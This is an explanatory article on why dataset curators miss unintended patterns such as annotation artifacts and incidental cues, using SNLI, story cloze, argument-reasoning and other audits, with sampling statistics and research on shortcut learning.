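# Why people miss the unintended patterns in the datasets they build

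## What a dataset teaches besides its intended lesson

A machine-learning dataset is a collection of examples from which a program, called a model, learns to do a task. In a labelled dataset, each example pairs an input with the answer the model should give, such as a photograph with the name of the animal in it. A dataset's curators are all the people who design, commission, select, filter or approve its examples. A large dataset may have many curators, including some who never read any of the examples.

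Curators put much of their effort into making each answer correct, but a set of correct answers can still contain patterns that nobody intended. If most photographs of cows show grass, a model can score well on cows by detecting grass, but it will then fail on a cow standing on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many such cases. In one, a model seemed to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans but had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the image. This worked because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others.

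### How people make a labelled dataset

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) is a good example because its makers described in detail how they built it. The task is to read one sentence, the premise, and decide whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is definitely true given the premise (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction).

For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) hired about 2,500 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions, one for each label. The instructions gave one worked example, about two dogs running through a field, and linked to an FAQ that warned workers not to reuse one sentence for many captions. For about a tenth of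 the pairs, four more workers then chose a label, and in 98% of those cases at least three of the five judgments, including the original writer's, agreed. The team split the 570,152 pairs into training, development and test sets and released them.

Some curators now use a language model instead of human writers. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave the SNLI instructions, almost unchanged, to GPT-4 and several other models to produce new versions of part of the corpus. The process is still much the same. Somebody writes instructions, a person or a program produces text, and somebody checks a sample of it.

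### How a model learns from the examples

During training, the model assigns a probability to each possible answer for a given input. A procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct answer more likely, and repeats this over the whole dataset. The procedure doesn't specify which features of the input matter, so any feature that tends to accompany an answer can help reduce the model's errors.

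Curators usually test a trained model on examples held back from the same dataset, which contain the same patterns. Geirhos and colleagues showed the effect of this with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. A simple neural network learned to tell them apart by position. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved.

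Large language models first learn to predict text by training on large amounts of it. Post-training then teaches them how to respond. It includes fine-tuning, which continues the training on a smaller set of prompts paired with good answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that before fine-tuning, a model given a question about the capital of France might continue with a question about the capital of Germany.

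Post-training also uses preference data, in which an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers can train a second model on those choices to score answers, then train the language model to give answers that score highly. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this method. Direct preference optimization skips the scoring model and trains the language model on the chosen and rejected answers.

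### The woman selling bamboo sticks

One SNLI premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues chose it as an example in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) because the three sentences written for it show three common habits.

| Label | Sentence written for it | Trace of how the writer made it |
|---|---|---|
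| Entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Vaguer words replace the woman and the two men |
| Neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | An added purpose |
| Contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | An added "not" |

Each sentence is a valid example. One woman and two men make three people, and "at least" allows for anyone the caption omits. The caption gives no reason for the sale, so the family may or may not exist. Selling ordinarily means taking money, so the label is correct, though someone could object that a seller in mid-conversation is not taking money at that moment.

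The patterns come from the quickest way to write each kind of sentence. A writer can make the caption's details vaguer to get a sentence that must be true, add a motive to get one that might be true, or add a negation to get one that is false. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, tested every word in SNLI for association with a label. They found that "there" was the strongest sign of entailment and that "to" and "for" were the strongest signs of neutral. All three words appear in the table under the labels they are associated with. "For" also appears in the contradiction, since these words make a label more likely but don't guarantee it.

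The "not" in the last sentence is an *incidental cue*, a feature of the examples that predicts the label or the desired response but isn't part of what the curator meant to teach. SNLI's curators wanted to teach a relation between two sentences, and "not" appears in only one of them. An *annotation artifact* is an incidental cue that arises from the way curators asked people to write or label the examples. The grass behind the cow is an incidental cue but not an annotation artifact, because cows stand on grass regardless of the photographer's instructions.

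Some of the unintended patterns in SNLI may come from the worked example shown to its writers. The example's true caption described two dogs as "animals outdoors", and its possible caption had some puppies running "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues think this primed the writers, but they inferred it from the resemblance between the example and the writers' sentences and did not rerun the task with a different example. Proebsting and Poliak put the same example in Llama 2's prompt and found that "catch" was a strong sign of neutral, the label for possible captions, in the sentences it generated. Language models often copy from their prompts, however, so the parallel with human writers is loose.

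Small changes to the bamboo item illustrate the remaining terms. "A woman is swimming in a pool" would contradict the caption, but it would also contradict almost any caption about a woman on dry land. GPT-4 relied on this so heavily that "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in its set of roughly 134,000 training pairs. This is *template reuse*, where many examples share one wording or layout and that form comes to predict the response.

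Now suppose the true sentence had read "Three individuals are present on a loading dock." The label would still be right, but a reader might guess that a machine wrote the sentence. A *stylistic tell* is a habit of vocabulary, length or formatting that reveals which writer, model or source produced a text. It doesn't help predict the label if every source supplies the same mix of labels. But if a curator took all the true sentences from one model and all the false ones from people, the tell would become an incidental cue.

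A model that answers "contradiction" whenever a sentence contains "not" is using a *shortcut*, a rule based on an incidental cue instead of the intended skill. The rule gives the right answer for the bamboo item. If the caption said the woman was giving her sticks away, the sentence about not taking money would be true, but the rule would still give "contradiction".

Curators can look for such cues by hiding the caption. Nobody can work out how "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" relates to a caption they have not seen. A *partial-input baseline* is a model that gets only part of each example, too little to do the task properly. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure. Curators choose the part to keep, cut every training and test example down to it, train a new model from scratch on the reduced training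 set, and measure its accuracy on the reduced test set. With three balanced labels, guessing is right about a third of the time. Gururangan and colleagues' simple classifier, which was given only hypotheses, was right about two-thirds of the time.

A model that sees only the hypothesis may score well partly because of general knowledge, as Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) point out in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. In one dataset, their model guessed correctly that experts are sentient and that a campaign is not. A high score also doesn't prove that a model given both sentences relies on the hypothesis alone. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) found that such models often used the premise to overcome misleading cues in the hypothesis.

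A low score from a model that sees only part of the input is even weaker evidence. Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, so that only the combination gave the label. A model given only one of the sentences could not use the code, but a model given both could get every label from it.

### Valid examples in a skewed collection

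The bamboo item needs no correction. Gururangan and colleagues write that artifacts do not make any particular example incorrect, and that the fault lies in the distribution of the sample. A model can learn unintended lessons from a carefully checked dataset mainly because it learns from frequencies across all the examples, while the curator judges them one at a time.

The SNLI checkers read a pair and chose the label that fitted. No set of answers to that question, however careful, could have shown how often "not" occurs among the contradictions. For that, somebody has to count. Poliak and colleagues used the ratio

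p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word),

which is the share of a word's appearances that carry a given label. If "not" appeared in 100 hypotheses and 80 of them were contradictions, the ratio would be 0.8, against one third for a word unconnected with the labels. (The figures are invented.) Training makes a model sensitive to exactly this sort of imbalance.

Gardner and colleagues showed how a dataset can become skewed even when every example is correctly labeled. Suppose film reviews are labeled positive or negative, and "amazing" would occur equally often in both if people wrote without bias. A writer who comes up with a negative review containing "amazing" finds it odd and, with probability r, discards it and starts again. Among the reviews that survive, the share of "amazing" reviews that are positive is 1/(2 − r). That share is one half if the writer discards none of the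 odd reviews, two thirds if they discard half, and one if they discard them all. Each surviving review has the right label, and the skew comes from the discarded ones, which a checker never sees. Collecting more data from the same writers doesn't change the proportion and only makes the skew easier to detect statistically.

The paper presents this as a rough model of the outcome, not an account of what goes on in a writer's head. It also rests on the strong assumption that no single word should predict the label in a test of language understanding. A company that only wants to sort real reviews may be happy for its classifier to rely on "amazing", because real reviewers use the word that way. Whether a cue counts as incidental therefore depends on what the curator was trying to teach.

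Choosing between datasets by label accuracy can favor the one with the stronger unintended pattern, as Proebsting and Poliak's data show. They checked 300 pairs by hand from both GPT-4's set and the human-written original, and agreed with 94% of the labels in GPT-4's set and 93% in the original. But the hypothesis alone was enough to predict the label more often in GPT-4's set.

In post-training, the skew may come from differences between datasets. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers assemble post-training data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. If the prompts in the coding chunk use unusually formal vocabulary, a model may learn to treat formal language as a request for code. The people who made the coding chunk could read every line without finding a mistake, because the pattern is visible only when their prompts are compared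 with those in other chunks.

### Four explanations for a missed pattern

There are four broad explanations for why curators don't catch these patterns before training. This grouping is a way to sort evidence that researchers mostly collected for other purposes, not an established theory.

The simplest explanation for a missed pattern is that nobody looked for it. Curators may check labels, spelling and offensive content but never count words by label or train a partial-input baseline. They may also look, but read too small a sample. "Sleeping" is among the strongest signs of contradiction in SNLI, because saying that someone is asleep contradicts nearly any activity, yet Gururangan and colleagues found the word in only 3.2% of the contradictions. Someone who reads thirty contradictions should expect to see it about once.

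Someone reading three hundred contradictions would meet the pattern nine or ten times. They might approve each label without noticing how many sleepers there were. Or they might notice, put it down to lazy writing, and not foresee its effect.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, study *side effects*, which are changes in a trained model's behaviour outside the subject of its training data. They cite an earlier experiment in which training on outdated names for birds led a model to respond as if it lived in the nineteenth century. Someone reading that data could easily see the old names, but to foresee the side effect they would have to predict that the names would change answers about subjects other than birds.

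Only one of the four explanations can account for why a particular reader missed a particular pattern, but a dataset has many readers and many patterns, so all four can apply at once. A curator can also run into them one after another, for example by starting to read larger samples and only then finding out how little they notice. The explanation that nobody looked only partly fits SNLI. Bowman and colleagues knew that an earlier dataset contained spurious patterns, which they attributed to its partly automatic construction. They also examined their own models' errors and saw that cues in single words sometimes misled the models. But their paper does not report a test on hypotheses alone.

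Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If nobody looked, a routine count or baseline may be enough, perhaps prompted by a question in the datasheet, the standard set of questions and answers that some curators publish with a dataset. If curators looked at too few examples, they can read more or, with less effort, run a computation over the whole dataset. If they overlooked a pattern in the examples they read, a larger sample is unlikely to help, and they need a display that puts similar examples side by side or tells them what to compare. If they saw the pattern but couldn't predict its consequences, these remedies help little. A more direct approach is to train a small model on the data and examine how it behaves, including on subjects that the data never mentions.

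## Why reading a sample of examples rarely reveals a regularity

Curators who check their data by hand usually read only a small part of it. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets and found 80 reported error rates. Of these, 64 came from a subset of the data, and the median subset was 200 examples. None of the papers gave a statistical reason for its sample size, and many used a round number.

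Curators of machine-written data read similar amounts. *Self-Instruct* (2022) used a language model to write training instructions and judged their quality from a sample of 200. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) describes an audit of 30 out of 54,888 examples, and *Agent-R²* (2026) describes an audit of 100 synthetic office tasks.

A few hundred examples can be enough to estimate how many labels are wrong, because every example counts towards the estimate. If the true error rate is 5%, a random sample of 456 will usually give an estimate within two percentage points of it. But only the examples that contain a word can show whether it predicts a label, and most words appear in few examples.

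### A test for single words

Gardner and colleagues use the term *competency problem* for a task in which no single feature, taken alone, gives any information about the label. Their reasoning is that the meaning of a sentence comes from how its words combine, so a competent reader would never decide from one word. In a dataset with three equally common labels, every word should then appear under each label a third of the time. Their test measures how far a word departs from this:

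z = (p − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p is the share of those occurrences that carry a particular label, and p0 is the share expected if the word and the label are unconnected. The denominator is the typical size of a chance fluctuation in p, so z is the difference between p and p0 divided by that size. About one in 700 unconnected words reaches z = 3 for a given label by chance.

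The more often a word appears, the less its skew toward one label varies by chance, so a slight skew in a very common word can be stronger evidence of a real pattern than a large skew in a rare one. Earlier researchers had mostly ranked words by the size of their skew, which favours rare words and misses ones like "to" and "near". Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI, with a threshold strict enough to allow for that many tests, and found many more skewed words than such a ranking would suggest. They found far fewer in a random quarter of the data, where each word appeared less often.

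A small bias is enough to produce a skew of this kind. The previous section described a model of a writer who sometimes discards an odd combination of word and label. Extended to three labels, the model gives the expected label a share of 1/(3 − 2r), where r is the fraction of odd combinations that the writer discards. If the writer discards one in four, the share rises from a third to 40%. The same arithmetic applies to a curator or program that filters finished examples.

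Hiring more writers helps if their habits differ, because the habits then tend to cancel out. It doesn't help with habits they share, such as those they pick up from the same instructions.

### What a reader of 200 examples can learn

Suppose a dataset has 500,000 examples and three equally common labels. A word occurs in 1% of the examples, and 40% of the examples containing it have the same label. A program that counts the whole dataset finds 5,000 examples with the word and calculates z = 10, which would almost never happen by chance.

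A curator who reads 200 examples should expect to see the word twice. With n = 2, the same skew gives z = 0.2, well within the range of chance. Two occurrences can't show a 40% share, because the label must appear on neither, one or both of them. Even if both carried the same label, that would be weak evidence, because it happens to a third of the unconnected words that occur exactly twice. A reader who followed up every such match would pursue many false leads.

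To reach z = 3, the curator would need about 450 occurrences, or 45,000 examples. Even then, about half of all samples of that size would fall below z = 3. That threshold is also too low for someone who doesn't know in advance which word to watch, because among 20,000 unconnected words, dozens would reach it by chance. Raising the threshold to about 4.7 keeps the risk of any false alarm near 5%, but the curator must then read about 110,000 examples.

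A stronger cue can be detected from fewer occurrences, but if it is rare, the curator may still have to read thousands of examples to find them. If a word occurs in one example in a thousand and carries one label 90% of the time, seven occurrences are enough for z = 3, but finding seven takes about 7,000 examples. Someone who reads 200 has an 82% chance of never seeing the word.

| Examples containing the cue | Occurrences carrying one label | Expected occurrences in 200 examples | Examples needed for z = 3 | Examples needed when checking 20,000 words |
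|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 2 | 45,000 | 110,000 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.2 | 7,000 | 16,000 |
| 10% | 65% | 20 | 200 | 500 |

The figures for the rare cue are rough because the formula uses an approximation that is inaccurate for small counts. If six of a word's seven occurrences carry the label, the formula gives z = 2.9, which implies a chance of about 1 in 600 that a word unconnected to the label would match it at least this often. The exact chance is about 1 in 150.

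All these calculations also assume that the reader keeps an exact count of how often each word appears under each label. Nobody reads like that, so the table gives a minimum, and real readers would probably need to see more examples. Psychologists have measured how well people judge such associations without counting.

### Why a model picks up faint cues

Unlike a person who reads a sample, a model trains on every example. Gardner and colleagues checked whether this makes models sensitive to the skewed words their test had found. They gave single words to a language model trained on SNLI and recorded the probability of each label. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z scores to the 50 with the lowest. The label's probability was higher for the high-scoring words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. In a similar dataset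 with about a hundredth as much data, the difference was 2.2 points. However, one-word inputs are very unnatural, and a model may treat the same word differently in a full sentence.

A classifier doesn't necessarily use every correlation in its training data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that in MNLI, a corpus similar to SNLI, the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. To find out which patterns like this a classifier relied on, Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model edit out each pattern while preserving the meaning, then measured how much the classifier's answer changed. Of ten patterns they tested, one classifier relied on nine and another on six, although both were trained on the same data.

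Models learn some cues and not others partly because of *simplicity bias*, the tendency of standard training methods to find simple rules. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested this with images that each had a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph in the other. Images in one class always paired a zero with a car, and images in the other always paired a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The trained networks used only the digit. When the researchers shuffled the photographs among the images, the networks' accuracy stayed the same.

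They also built artificial data in which the simplest feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while more complex features could give 100%. The networks still relied on the simplest one. Later work suggests that the effect is less absolute. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) studied the digits and photographs again, isolated the features it ranked as most important inside the networks, and found that networks generally do learn features from the photograph.

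*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that determine whether a model will use a feature. *Predictivity* is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and *availability* is how easily the model can extract it from the input. In one experiment, a feature that was right 90% of the time competed with one that was right 85% of the time, but the less predictive feature's values were made 64 times as large. Networks relied on the less predictive feature more than the best possible classifier would. This bias was small in models without a nonlinear step and larger in deeper networks.

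The team then drew images containing a circle and a square whose colours each partly predicted the label. When the circle was much larger, a standard image network relied more on its colour, even if the square's colour predicted the label better. However, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation to the true label, so the two properties are not fully independent.

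A *machine-salient feature* is one that a model readily picks up and uses, whether or not a person notices it. In text, the presence of a single word is a plausible example, because a model receives words or pieces of words as input but has to learn how two sentences relate. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) found that language models match the frequencies of single words and word pairs early in training, before they fit more complex structure.

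Simplicity may not be the cause of this order. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, raises the possibility that models learn frequent patterns first, and that frequent patterns happen to be simple. Changing the training data and comparing the resulting models would best answer such questions, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers rarely do this at realistic scale because of the cost.

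### More data can remove a shortcut or add one

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict when a model will give up a simple cue. They treat learning as compression. A rule has a fixed cost, the number of bits needed to describe it, and a running cost, the extra bits needed for each example because the rule predicts imperfectly. The total is

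fixed cost + N × running cost,

where N is the number of training examples, and the theory predicts that a network will learn the rule with the lowest total.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes half a bit per example, while the intended rule takes 1,100 bits and wastes a tenth of a bit per example. The intended rule gives the shorter total description only beyond 2,500 examples, so more data fixes the problem in this case.

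More data can also make a network rely on an unintended pattern. In one study, researchers trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than five. In some versions, they added watermarks that also predicted the answer, with many patterns that a network had to memorise. With a moderate amount of data the networks relied on the digit's shape, and with more data they switched to the watermarks. Across all the versions, the theoretical predictions of the switching points had a correlation of 0.976 with the observed ones. The theory treats each rule as using a separate feature, but real networks blend features and switch gradually.

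Collecting more data gives the model more evidence for an obscure cue, but a curator who still reads only 200 examples learns no more than before.

A model can sometimes learn a pattern from very few examples. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern to a few images of one class in datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. They added the same pattern to test images and counted how often it noticeably raised the predicted probability of that class. When the pattern was strong random noise spread across the image, three training examples were enough for a clear effect in all three datasets. Small patterns in one place generally had less effect.

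A person who read 200 of 60,000 images would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of those three. Even a curator with a complete count might not flag them. Each dataset had ten classes, so if a pattern unrelated to class appeared in three images, all three would belong to a given class about once in a thousand tries. Such a match is weak evidence when the curator is checking thousands of candidate patterns. Training lacks the safeguard against false alarms that a statistical test has, so a model can learn from coincidences that a careful statistician would ignore.

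### Whether every correlation is a fault

Gardner and colleagues treat every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, meaning that a model shouldn't rely on it. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, disputes this with the example of a one-line review that calls a pizza amazing. In a dataset written by pizza lovers, both "pizza" and "amazing" might predict a positive label. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. The correlation with "pizza" would also disappear among reviewers who dislike pizza, while it is much harder to imagine a group of reviewers who use "amazing" negatively.

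He also shows that the test can miss words that matter. If half the positive reviews in a dataset say the food was delicious and half say it wasn't disappointing, while half the negative ones say it was disappointing and half say it wasn't delicious, then neither the adjective nor the negation predicts the label alone, but together they determine it. Real language would almost never be so evenly balanced, so he expects nearly every word to have some correlation with the label. A curator has to use knowledge of the task to decide which of those correlations are likely to cause trouble.

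*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label from features that the label partly depends on, such as negation. It argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks, and that a model should not simply become insensitive to those features.

These criticisms weaken the claim that every correlation is a defect, but they don't affect the sampling argument, because a curator needs just as many examples to detect a harmless correlation as a harmful one. If Eisenstein is right, the curator's job is harder than the arithmetic suggests, because a full count of a large dataset would produce a long list of words, and someone would still have to judge which of them matter.

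### The limits of balancing

Dataset builders can balance skewed data by adding or removing examples until the cue no longer predicts the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this can't fully succeed. Their smallest example has four training texts, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word appears once under each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model could memorise the four pairs, and would then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

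Curators could also balance pairs of words, then triples, and so on. If they continued up to the length of the longest text, no combination of words would predict the label, so a model would have nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether stopping somewhere in between would remove all the harmful correlations and keep the useful ones.

Word pairs are also much harder to check than single words. A vocabulary of 20,000 words has about 200 million pairs. If two words each occur independently in 1% of examples, they occur together in one example in 10,000, or 50 times in a dataset of 500,000. If 40% of those 50 carry one label, z is only 1. The same skew that gave z = 10 for a single word is undetectable in a pair, even with a perfect count of the whole dataset.

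Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance is desirable. People rely on default assumptions, such as that someone who receives a gift is pleased, and a model without such defaults would understand less. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather train models on more negation and sarcasm, and let them decline to answer when the text is unclear. But they don't want models to use social stereotypes as defaults.

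Gardner and colleagues give some evidence about when partial balancing helps. In one method, people make small edits to existing examples and then relabel them. The theory suggests that, to remove the skew between words and labels, these edits should change the label about half the time. In a set of yes-or-no questions, where edits to a typical word changed the label 43% of the time, almost all the skew disappeared from the edited examples. In a set of film reviews, where every edit changed the label, the edited reviews were about as skewed as the originals. This is probably because people who turn a positive review into a negative one replace "amazing" with a word like "awful", which keeps each word under its usual label.

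### Cues common enough to see

Sampling theory explains why readers miss weak or rare cues, but not why they would miss a cue that appears many times in the examples they read. In GPT-4's version of SNLI, someone who read 200 training pairs would see the phrase "swimming in a pool" about 15 times. Even if only four fifths of those pairs were contradictions, z would be 3.8.

Patterns in features such as length and layout are even easier to detect, because every example has these features. Suppose that half the sentences in a dataset are long, and that half of the long ones carry the neutral label. A sample of 200 examples would contain about 100 long sentences and give z = 3.5. The hard part is thinking to compare lengths at all. Programs have a similar limitation, since they can count words without guidance but can't test for a sentence template or a writing style until somebody defines it.

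Some evidence suggests that people can misjudge what they are looking for even when they read a large enough sample. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* describes the case of TACRED, a dataset about relations between people, organisations and other things named in text. Its curators inspected 300 examples and estimated that 6.7% of the labels were wrong. Another team later inspected the whole dataset and put the figure at 23.9%. The review treats this as a lesson about sample size, but a random sample of 300 should have come within about three percentage points of the true figure. Most of the gap probably arose because the two teams judged similar examples differently, and reading more examples would not have fixed that.

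## Audits of finished datasets

An audit tests a finished dataset for unintended patterns, usually after its release. The auditors may be outsiders or the people who built the dataset. Most published audits count how often each word appears with each label, train a model on only part of each input (a partial-input baseline), or do both. Both methods use every example, so they avoid the sampling problem of reading only 200. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2021) surveys this work and lists four language tasks in which models did well on incomplete inputs: inference, argument reasoning, fact verification and reading comprehension.

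### The inference audits of 2018

Three teams independently published tests of SNLI's hypotheses in 2018. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that classifies a text by its words and its pairs of neighbouring words. From the hypotheses alone, it correctly labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test set, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. They repeated the test on MultiNLI, a later corpus that people wrote in much the same way but from more varied premises, including fiction, letters and telephone speech. The program correctly labelled 53.9% of examples from the kinds of text it was trained on and 52.3% from new kinds, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

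To find the words that gave the labels away, they computed the pointwise mutual information of each word and label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The score is zero if the word and the label occur together as often as they would by chance, and positive if they do so more often. The team first added 100 to every count so that a few coincidences wouldn't put very rare words at the top of the list.

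| Label | Telltale words in SNLI | Telltale words in MultiNLI | Probable writing habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors, instrument, animal | some, something, various | Replace a detail with a vaguer one |
| Neutral | tall, sad, first, favorite | because, popular, many | Add a plausible detail or a reason |
| Contradiction | nobody, sleeping, cat | never, no, nothing | Deny the premise or swap in something incompatible |

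Some of these words reflect the source of the premises. Many of the SNLI photographs show dogs, and a writer who needs a false sentence about a dog can replace "dog" with "cat".

The length of a hypothesis was also a cue to its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of the entailments have seven or fewer. Some writers seem to have made entailments by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of the entailments use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses.

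Counting single words underestimates how well a hypothesis alone predicts its label. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) searched both corpora for patterns of up to three words, allowing gaps between them. In SNLI, 85.2% of the hypotheses that contain "video games" are contradictions, and 99.7% of those that contain "tall human" are neutral. A classifier that used these patterns was right 64.4% of the time on SNLI, compared with 60.2% for one that used single words.

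Poliak and colleagues tested ten inference datasets, and on six of them a model given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label. It beat that baseline by the most on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets in which people had written the hypotheses. But hypotheses also contained cues to the label in datasets where nobody had written them to fit one. On a dataset of sentences that a program had generated from older linguistic annotations, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, against 65.4% for the most common label and 80.6% for the best published model that used the whole input. In another dataset, the false examples were made by replacing one word with a bad paraphrase. This sometimes produced broken sentences such as "That is the way the system creations", so poor grammar could help reveal the label. These incidental cues are not annotation artifacts in the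 usual sense, because they come from a conversion procedure and not from the way people wrote.

On the other four datasets, the model scored exactly as well as it would have by always giving the most common label, in most cases because it had learned to do that. The hypotheses in these datasets may still contain cues. In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) trained a hypothesis-only model on SNLI and tested it on SICK, one of the four. They measured how often the model scores a label higher on a random example that has that label than on a random example that doesn't. The figure for SICK was 62.5%, where random guessing would give 50%. This measure can detect a signal too weak to change the model's final answer, which may explain why Poliak and colleagues' test found none.

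The same habits can also mislead a model. On JOCI, a dataset about what is likely to follow from a sentence, the model trained on SNLI scored close to 50% and one trained on MultiNLI scored 45.9%, slightly worse than guessing. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether such patterns are faults in the data or partly reflect how people naturally express these relations.

### Cues in stories, arguments, pictures and quiz answers

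In the story cloze task, a system reads the first four sentences of a story and picks the better of two endings. In one story, John tries to attract a girl at work by acting silly, she tells him to grow up, and he confesses that he wanted her to like him. In the right ending she is charmed and gives him a second chance. In the wrong one he is happy about being rejected.

This dataset was built with unusual care. The same worker wrote both endings of each story, so a model couldn't tell the endings apart by author. Both endings had to make sense when read alone. Other workers then rated the complete stories, and only the clear cases were kept. The makers also tested nine baseline methods, some of which used surface features of the text, and all nine scored close to chance.

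In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017), a simple linear classifier picked the right ending to a story 72.4% of the time without access to the story itself. The best system at the time scored only 2.3 points more. The classifier used the length of each ending and short sequences of words or letters. Right endings had more pronouns and exclamation marks, while wrong ones had more negative words such as "hates". Right endings averaged 8.75 words and wrong ones 8.47, a difference too small to notice by reading.

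Having one person write both endings removed the differences between writers, but not the difference between writing a right ending and writing a wrong one. The nine baselines may have missed this difference because the official training set contains only complete stories with their original endings, so a model trained on it can't learn how people write wrong endings. Schwartz and colleagues trained their classifier on 3,366 endings from the development set, which has both right and wrong endings.

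Another audit examined the dataset of arguments described in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal et al., 2017). Each item has a claim, a reason and two possible *warrants*, which are unstated assumptions that would connect the reason to a conclusion. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong one is that they all do, in which case the supposed choice would count against the claim.

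BERT, a language model from 2018, chose the right warrant 77% of the time in its best run, three percentage points below untrained people. Niven and Kao (2019) doubted in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* that it could do this by reasoning, because the items require world knowledge that nobody had supplied. They looked for cue words and measured each one's coverage and productivity. A word's *coverage* is the share of items in which only one of the two warrants contains it. Its *productivity* is the share of those items in which the warrant containing it is the right one. The strongest cue was "not", with a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%.

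Someone who always picked the warrant with "not" and guessed on the remaining items would be right about 57% of the time (0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5), so BERT must have used more than this one word. When Niven and Kao gave it only the warrants, without the claim or the reason, its best run reached 71%.

The dataset's design allowed a more decisive test. In each item, the wrong warrant supports the opposite claim, so negating the claim produces a second valid item in which that warrant is right. In a test set containing both versions, every warrant is right once and wrong once, so features of the warrants alone cannot help a model choose between them. BERT's best score on that set was 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

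In visual question answering, a system answers a question about a photograph. Gururangan and colleagues cite three studies from 2016 and 2017 which found that systems exploited biases in the main dataset for this task. One, *Making the V in VQA Matter* by Goyal and colleagues, reported that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" was correct 87% of the time. Workers wrote the questions while looking at the pictures, and people seldom ask about things that aren't there.

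TruthfulQA is a set of questions that tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions. In 2025, Turner and Kurzeja showed that a few simple rules could pick the right answer from its multiple-choice options nearly 80% of the time with the question hidden. A model could therefore score well for truthfulness by learning how the test's writers composed right and wrong options.

### Tracing cues to writers and instructions

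A small group of workers often writes most of a dataset. One worker wrote 24% of the examples in OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) trained BERT to identify which of a dataset's five most productive workers, if any, had written an example. They scored it with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a worker's examples that the model finds with the share of its attributions that are right. The model scored 0.8 for the most productive OpenBookQA worker and between 0.76 and 0.91 for the top five in CommonsenseQA, another set of questions. For MultiNLI, which had 380 writers, the scores were below 0.5.

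A writer's style is relevant to a model only if it helps predict the answers. When each example included the identity of the worker who wrote it, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could have been due to chance.

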